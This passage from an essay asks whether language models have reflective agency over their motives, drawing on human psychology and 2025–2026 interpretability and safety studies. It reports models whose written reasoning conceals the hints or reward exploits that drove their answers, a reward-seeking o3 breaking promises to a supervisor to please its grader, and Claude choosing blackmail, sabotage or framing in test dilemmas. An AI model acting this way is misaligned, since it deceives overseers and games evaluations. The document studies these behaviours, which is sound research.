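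One failed replication should not count for too much. It was part of a large project called SCORE, and Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues report in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences* that only about half of the 164 papers the project tested replicated. Other studies of mental contrasting may prove more reliable. Sevincer, Schröder and colleagues (2024) report in *Low working memory reduces the use of mental contrasting* that people use the technique less when their working memory is low. This fits the idea that setting a wish beside an obstacle takes up room in a limited workspace. But someone who gives up a goal because she expects to fail has judged her chances, and may still think the goal worth having.

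An older experiment comes closer to testing the fifth capacity. Milton Rokeach (1971) asked students to rank 18 values, then told some of them that students at their university had on average ranked freedom first and equality eleventh. He suggested that these averages showed that the students cared more about their own freedom than about other people's, and invited them to compare their own rankings. Some months later, the students who were told this were more likely than the others to respond to a letter from the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation. More than a year after the session, they had also raised equality in their rankings more than the others had.

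Rokeach's experiment produced much of what an assessment should. The students compared two things they valued, and the change lasted and affected what they did in a different setting. But Rokeach made it fairly obvious which answer he approved of, so some students may have changed to avoid looking selfish. The experiment is more than fifty years old, and it needs a large preregistered replication before anyone relies on it.

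### Cause, check or account

The evidence for the three roles differs in strength, and also in whether it concerns choices, actions or motives:

| Role of conscious reflection | Best evidence | How good it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause of the change | If-then plans alter behaviour; Rokeach's students changed their ranking of values | Good for small changes in behaviour, thin for motives |
| Check on the change | People corrected about half of the altered political answers in one study, but detected at most 22% in another and missed most switched faces | Mixed |
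| Account given afterwards | People explain choices they never made as confidently as real ones | Good for choices, though people may still explain real choices correctly |

Strandberg's participants corrected about half of the altered answers, but voters surveyed during the Swedish election campaign noticed no larger a share of the changes than people noticed with faces, even though people have more to compare a political answer with, such as their other opinions and past statements. So we can't assume that reflection will protect a motive just because the motive is tied to much of a person's life, as the employee's concern for her friends is.

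The three roles in the employee's story would look the same to an observer, and quite possibly to the employee too. To tell them apart, researchers would have to randomly choose who learns about a hidden motive, then measure the motive itself some weeks later, as in the proposed violinist experiment.

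## Crediting agency to AI systems whose reasoning is not reported

Researchers can make two copies of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, change one belief in one copy and compare how the two behave. Nobody can do this with the employee to test whether a belief affects when they go home. Researchers can also record what happens inside the model at every step and alter it while the model is working. But a model is harder to study than a person in one respect, because it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including many explanations of why people did things. It can therefore give a plausible account of its motives whether or not it has any access to them.

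Here, a model's motive means only a goal that moves it to act. Whether the model feels anything is a separate question, as it was for the employee's wish for admiration.

### Activations and written reasoning

A language model represents each token in a text, which is a word or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations, and passes them through dozens of layers. Each layer adds something to the list, partly by drawing on the activations of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next one, picks one with a high score, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Many recent models also write a "chain of thought" before they answer.

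A model's computation happens in its activations. Its written reasoning is output that it then takes back as input, so it resembles notes more than a thought. Notes can be essential, as when someone multiplies two long numbers on paper. But a person can also do a sum in her head and write nothing, or write down a method she didn't use.

A model's reasoning can go unreported because the model never wrote it down, as when the employee leaves a clear thought unspoken. It can also go unreported because the written account is inaccurate, like her claim that the project needed her. Or the model may be unable to put the reasoning into words, just as a skilled typist can't say where most of the letters are on a keyboard.

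These cases have different implications for the access requirement. A thought that a model didn't write down may still have been available to all its other processing. An inaccurate account of its reasoning suggests a lack of access, but a model might also have the right information and write something else. Reasoning that a model can't put into words is the most likely to be inaccessible, although, as Block's chimpanzees illustrate, a content could guide planning without having a name.

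### Reasoning that a model leaves unwritten

Models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), published by an Anthropic team in July 2026, gives the most detailed evidence so far about what such silent reasoning is like. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the team calculated which pattern of activations made the model more likely to say it, immediately or later, on average across a thousand texts. They could then read the activations at any point as a short list of words the model was ready to use. They call the part of the activations built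 from these patterns the J-space.

In one example, the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". It answered "8" without mentioning a spider, but the pattern for "spider" appeared in its middle layers. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". Across 50 such questions, swapping the pattern produced the answer that fitted the new word 70% of the time in two Claude models and 54% of the time in a smaller one.

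Another experiment comes close to separating global access from local processing. The model read a passage in Spanish that never named the language, and the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. The results were similar for eight passages in all.

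So the model seems to use the same fact in two ways, only one of which goes through the J-space. A task involving line lengths shows how information can move between these uses. When the model continued a text with regular line breaks, it broke lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear there, and changing them changed the answer. Before the question, the line length was rather like a preconscious motive.

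The J-space is also small: it typically holds about 25 word patterns at once and accounts for no more than a tenth of the variation in the activations. When the researchers suppressed its contents, the model could still write fluently, classify text and answer many factual questions, but under the heaviest suppression its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero.

In their commentary on these findings, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Lionel Naccache (2026) describe several close similarities between the J-space and the human workspace and call the discovery a landmark. They have some reason to welcome it, since it favours their theory. The Anthropic team is more cautious about the architecture. It found no clearly separate specialised processors, and the broadcasting happens as information passes up through the layers rather than through the feedback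 loops that the theory describes in the brain.

The researchers looked for patterns that lead to words, so they were bound to find a connection between the J-space and speech. The more impressive finding is that the same patterns also carry the steps of silent reasoning, which the method did not guarantee. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explanation from outside Anthropic, includes a small reproduction on an openly available model and compares the Spanish result to Block's access consciousness. The method finds only concepts that have a single token as a name, so it could miss a motive like "wanting to look competent to whoever is checking" even if that motive were widely available in the model.

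These experiments explain how a model can have information widely available and report it badly. A model can use the contents of its J-space without writing them down, and it usually writes what the task calls for. It didn't mention the spider, for example, because nobody asked about it. In safety tests, words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" sometimes appeared in the J-space when the model's text contained no such reasoning. That is more worrying, but the presence of a word doesn't establish a motive. Similarly, the employee might have the word "admiration" in mind because she was resisting the wish for it.

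### Accounts that leave out the reason

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning is accurate by planting an influence and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 openly available models 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints. For example, a hint might say which answer the user favoured, or expose information about how the answer would be graded. Hints changed the models' answers 10,276 times. The written reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model.

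Adding any sentence to a question can change a model's answer, and if the new answer matches the hint by coincidence, the model has no influence to acknowledge. Such coincidences could explain why even the best model fell short of 100%, but they are unlikely to explain a rate of 40%. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the exact figures depend on who or what does the classifying. Models acknowledged the hint least often when it encouraged consistency (35.5%) or agreement with the user (53.9%). Helzer and Dunning found that people who go along with their peers also underestimate how much their peers influence them.

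Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that models recognise the influence and then suppress it, though "suppress" may be too strong, since a final answer is usually short and people also leave out most of how they reached a conclusion. A keyword search can also count a passing mention of a hint as an admission that the hint mattered. Even so, the gap is a reason not to treat a missing explanation in the answer as a sign that the model had no access to the reason.

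Earlier results looked worse. Young cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Those models are now old, and Young's results vary so much between models that no single figure describes every model.

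Planted hints are artificial, but models also give inaccurate reasoning without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that gave the same answer to logically contradictory questions and justified it with different reasoning each time. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when asked whether the second is longer than the first. The people who preferred a man as police chief did something similar when they changed their view of what the job required.

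The best-known case of a model misdescribing its own method concerns addition. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that a model adds two numbers partly with something like a lookup table. One component is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it makes answers ending in 5 more likely. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the method taught in schools, carrying the one.

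This was confabulation, but it has limited relevance to motives, since people can assess their motives without knowing how their brains retrieve the answer to 6 + 9. The hint experiments are more relevant, because a model that wrongly says it chose an answer on its merits has misreported its reason for choosing it.

### Can a model look inward?

A model can describe itself accurately without looking inward. For example, it can correctly say that it is a language model because its training taught it to. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published in 2025) therefore requires more than accuracy. The description must also depend on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. The model must not have inferred the state from its own earlier output. It must also represent the state as its own,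 rather than just output a word that happens to be active. Lindsey tested this last condition only indirectly.

Jack Lindsey recorded the activations associated with a concept, added them to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, detected the injection and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time when the layer and injection strength were well chosen. In his example, the model detected the injection before writing anything that could have revealed the concept.

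A success rate of 20% is enough to show that the ability exists, but it makes denials nearly worthless. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up, used a prompt telling the model that half the trials would contain an injected thought and half would not. Suppose a model detects 20% of injections and never reports one that isn't there. When it says it notices nothing, the chance that there was an injection is

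(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.44

The model's denial lowers the chance that it was trying to please someone only from 50% to 44%. If models detect their motives no better than this, even a sincere denial is very weak evidence.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the card trick with photographs. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked about it. The model responded that the word was an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. So the model was apparently comparing what it had said with what it had been about to say, which the people who received the wrong photograph mostly failed to do. The comparison could still give the wrong result, because Lindsey had altered the activations it relied on.

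These reports seem to depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues split the activations for various concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Injecting the part inside often led the model to report the concept, even though it made up only 6% or 7% of the variation, while injecting the rest rarely did. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) likewise concludes that models can monitor only a small subset of their activations. These findings are the best evidence for reasoning that a model can't put into words. Much of it seems to be low-level processing, such as grammar, so being unable to assess it would be no great loss.

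None of these experiments asked a model to find a motive. The closest they come to that kind of self-monitoring is a test in which Gurnee and colleagues told a model to copy a sentence without thinking about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. "Damn" and words for failure usually appeared in the J-space, though much less often in a version of the model that had not yet learned to act as an assistant. Perhaps the model was registering that it had failed to control its thoughts. But the team didn't show that the failure caused these words, and the instruction alone might have brought them up.

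### Reading a motive from behaviour

If a model's reports are unreliable, researchers can try to infer its motives from its behaviour, but different motives often lead to the same behaviour. During reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model whose motive is to do what its developers intended will behave like one whose motive is to get a high score, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

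*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to distinguish reward-seeking from other motives. The researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost, while the leaders of OpenAI, the model's developer, valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

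The team applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training:

| | Breaks the promise if the documents say the grader rewards completion | Breaks it if they say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's behavior depended on which person was the grader. The documents can't have just taught it how to behave, because the documents for both copies described someone who valued honesty and someone who valued finishing the task. Over the training run, the grader's influence also tended to grow on 14 sets of coding tasks, while differences between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed little.

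This is much better evidence of a motive than the goal-priming experiments provide. The effect is very large, and the method doesn't rely on asking the model anything. Its weakness is that about 300 attempts by one version of a model are more like one person tested 300 times than like 300 people. The figures describe those versions of o3 accurately, but a different training run might have produced a model that behaves differently.

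The method also doesn't reveal why the model seeks the grader's approval. It might seek approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal. Likewise, the employee would need to know whether she enjoyed admiration or wanted a promotion before she could judge the motive properly.

Two versions of o3 wrote openly about their graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts from tests designed to bring this out, but took the action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So at least some of the time, the motive affected their actions without appearing in their written reasoning.

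### Values that someone else has changed

The employee's judgment showed in a change that appeared wherever her reason applied. Training can produce broad changes in a model too, though it doesn't always. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. It took the unethical option 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining similar temptations reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%.

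The team also trained the model on conversations even less like the test, in which a user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. This achieved the same improvement with a small fraction of the text, and the model also did better on a broader set of tests. When the team instead trained it directly on situations like those in the test, its behaviour improved on the test but not in separate audits. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that Anthropic increasingly needs to study what happens inside its models, partly to anticipate how training will affect their alignment with what developers intend. This suggests that developers can't yet reliably predict which changes will carry over to new situations.

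Broad change in a model trained on reasons doesn't show that the model understood them and changed its mind, because such change can have other causes. Kutasov and colleagues also improved behaviour by training on fictional stories about admirable AIs, which may have altered the model's idea of what AIs are like. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if some of its good behaviour belonged to a character it was playing.

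Even a deep and lasting change of this kind is not self-revision, because the model's own assessment of its old motives played no part in it. The researchers chose the model's new values and the training examples, and they ran the training. Similarly, if a surgeon could remove the employee's wish for admiration while she slept, she would wake up with better motives, but she would not have exercised reflective agency.

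Counterfactual reflection training, a technique from Gurnee and colleagues, is a harder case. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks and asked it to reflect, for instance on the most honest thing it could do. They then trained it to answer with reflections it had written itself, based on Anthropic's written principles, which it could see as it wrote. They never trained it to act differently in the tasks, but when they later tested its honesty without interrupting it, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on one test and from 0.38 to 0.05 on another, where 1 was the worst possible score.

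Words like "honestly" and "ethical" now appeared in the J-space during the tests. When the team suppressed these words, the first score went back up to 0.22 and the second to 0.23. So what the model would say if asked to reflect affected what it did even when nobody asked. Defenders of reflection hope that reflection plays this role in people. But Anthropic had supplied the principles and decided the model should adopt them. The model had learned to have certain thoughts about what it was doing, and nothing suggests that it had weighed the principles against its existing motives and preferred them.

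People don't choose their first values either, but we don't conclude from this that they can't revise those values later. Training could give a model both its values and the ability to assess them. The training would then be like an upbringing, and we would have to look for self-revision in what the model did afterwards.

### From people to machines

The human experiments suggest an argument for taking unreported agency in machines seriously:

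1. People pursue goals, and perhaps adjust how they pursue them, without being able to report those goals.
2. They are still agents when they do this.
3. So a lack of report does not rule out agency in people.
4. Nothing about AI systems makes report more important for their agency than for ours.
5. So a lack of report does not rule out agency in an AI system.

The first step is weak if it relies on goal priming, whose results have often failed to replicate independently. The experiments on masked rewards and instructions are more reliable, but their participants knew what they were trying to do. The argument can start from animals instead. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar, then made the sugar unpleasant by pairing it with illness. When the rats next had access to the lever, they pressed it less, although it gave no sugar during this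 test and pressing had never made them ill. They seem to have been pressing to get sugar, a goal they could not report.

A deeper problem with the inference from people to machines is that unreported processes in people belong to someone who has global access to a great deal else. When the employee's brain corrects a typing error without her noticing, the process takes its goal and standards from her. She decided to write the report, knows what it is for and would notice if the corrections started going wrong. The fact that a process within an agent can work without global access doesn't show that a system with no global access could be an agent.

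If Gurnee and colleagues are right, language models may have something like global access, which would make them more like people than the objection assumes. But then the argument supports only the more modest point that a system can have access to things it doesn't write down, and no longer supports agency without access.

Even if every step is right, the argument shows only that a system's failure to report its reasoning doesn't rule out agency. The same is true of a thermostat, which can't report its goals, and that is no reason to credit it with agency. The case for agency has to rest on what a system does and how it works. And because the human evidence is strongest for pursuing goals and adjusting means, the argument doesn't support the claim that a system assesses its motives without reporting it.

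### What agency might require

Some people think that goal-directed control is enough for agency. A system acts for a goal if it picks actions because of their expected results, and picks differently when it expects different results. This view fits the rats and the later version of o3, whose behaviour is easier to predict if we think of it as seeking the grader's approval. Critics may say that the view counts too many things as agents, but its defenders can require flexibility that a thermostat lacks. It seems right as an account of the first capacities on the scale. Frankfurt's wanton addict is an agent in this sense, and clever wantons can do a lot of harm. But being an agent in this sense doesn't show that a system can judge its own goals.

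On another view, reflective agency requires global access, which some AI systems may have. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents could easily meet the conditions of global workspace theory, if they don't already. These programs surround a language model with separate stores for observations, plans and memories. The argument is about phenomenal consciousness, but its point about architecture applies to access too. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues (2025) propose checking AI systems for features drawn from theories of consciousness, including specialised systems that work in parallel and a limited-capacity workspace that broadcasts to all of them.

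Having a workspace is not enough, because the motive also has to enter it. A language agent might pass its plan to every part of the program while its concern for the grader stays only in the activations of the model that wrote the plan. The agent would then have global access to its plan but not to its motive, much like the employee when she told her friend that the project needed her.

It is also unclear why an AI system should need a workspace for this, because the causal version of the access requirement is about human brains and the constitutive version has no agreed defence. The suppression experiment gives a more direct reason to think it does. When the J-space was suppressed, the model failed at questions that required it to find one fact and use it to find another. Judging a motive takes at least that much multi-step reasoning, so something like the causal version is probably true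 of models like these.

But the same experiment suggests that writing can partly substitute for the J-space. Suppression did much less damage to mathematics when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it could read each result back. If so, a model might be able to assess in writing a motive that it couldn't assess silently. It would still need an accurate description of the motive to start from, and it might get a better one from a log of its actions than from introspection.

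A more practical position is that reports matter as evidence, whether or not agency requires them. This is somewhat persuasive for the fifth capacity, since it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a system has judged a motive or merely lost it. But a model's reports deserve weight only when someone has shown that they depend on the state they describe, as Lindsey's criteria require. Researchers also now have other sources of evidence. Højmark and colleagues identified a motive by changing beliefs, and Gurnee and colleagues observed and altered an unspoken step in a model's reasoning. Refusing to credit a model with a goal until it reports having one would mean ignoring this better evidence.

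### Testing the five capacities

Each of the five capacities calls for a different test, and none of these tests needs to rely on what the model says about itself:

| Capacity | Test | What the model should do if it has the capacity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Pursuing a goal | Changed belief: teach two copies different things about which action achieves the goal | Each copy chooses the action it takes to be effective |
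| 2. Adjusting the means | Blocked route: remove the usual way of reaching the goal, leaving one that training never rewarded | It finds and uses the new route |
| 3. Settling conflicts between goals | Rising price: make one goal cost more and more of another | It switches at about the same price in different tasks |
| 4. Dropping or devaluing a goal | Devaluation: teach it that the outcome is no longer worth having, without letting it practise | It stops at once, as the rats did |
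| 5. Assessing a motive and revising it | Reform: show it evidence of its own motive, without rewarding any change | The motive weakens wherever the reason against it applies, and stays weaker |

Højmark and colleagues have already run the first test, but their results don't establish that the model dropped a goal. The later version of o3 almost stopped breaking promises when its documents said that the grader preferred honesty. If its goal was the grader's approval, it kept that goal and changed the means. To test devaluation, the researchers would have to leave the grader's preferences unchanged and teach the model that nobody would ever use the score.

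The reform test has a particular problem with a model that wants to please graders. Suppose the researchers show it a record of the promises it has broken, and it starts keeping them. It may have judged its motive and changed, or it may have concluded that whoever showed it the record would like it to behave better. In the second case, the improvement comes from the motive it appears to have given up. Højmark and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. When they stated the grader's preference openly, some models recognised a test and sided with the user because they thought that would score well.

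The researchers' own method could help test whether a model that breaks fewer promises after seeing its record is only pleasing the grader in a new way. Before showing the record, they would train one copy on documents saying that graders reward models for correcting their past behavior, and another on documents saying that graders mark them down for it. Both copies would still believe that graders reward finishing the task. If broken promises fell from 87% to 20% in the first copy but stayed at 87% in the second, the model would only be pleasing the grader. If they fell to 20% in both, that explanation would fail. A third copy would read a record of another model's broken promises, to check whether any reminder of honesty has the same effect.

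The researchers would also have to check that the change lasted. A model's trained parameters normally stay the same while people use it, so a new conversation starts with the old motive in place unless the system can keep notes. Suppose it writes a note about not putting the grader first, reads it at the start of each later task, and goes back to breaking promises as soon as someone deletes the file. This relapse may not show that the system had only restrained its motive without revising it, because the employee might well be back at her desk the next night if someone erased everything she had thought about her late evenings. A fairer test would keep the notes and use tasks they don't cover, to see whether the grader still influenced the system as much.
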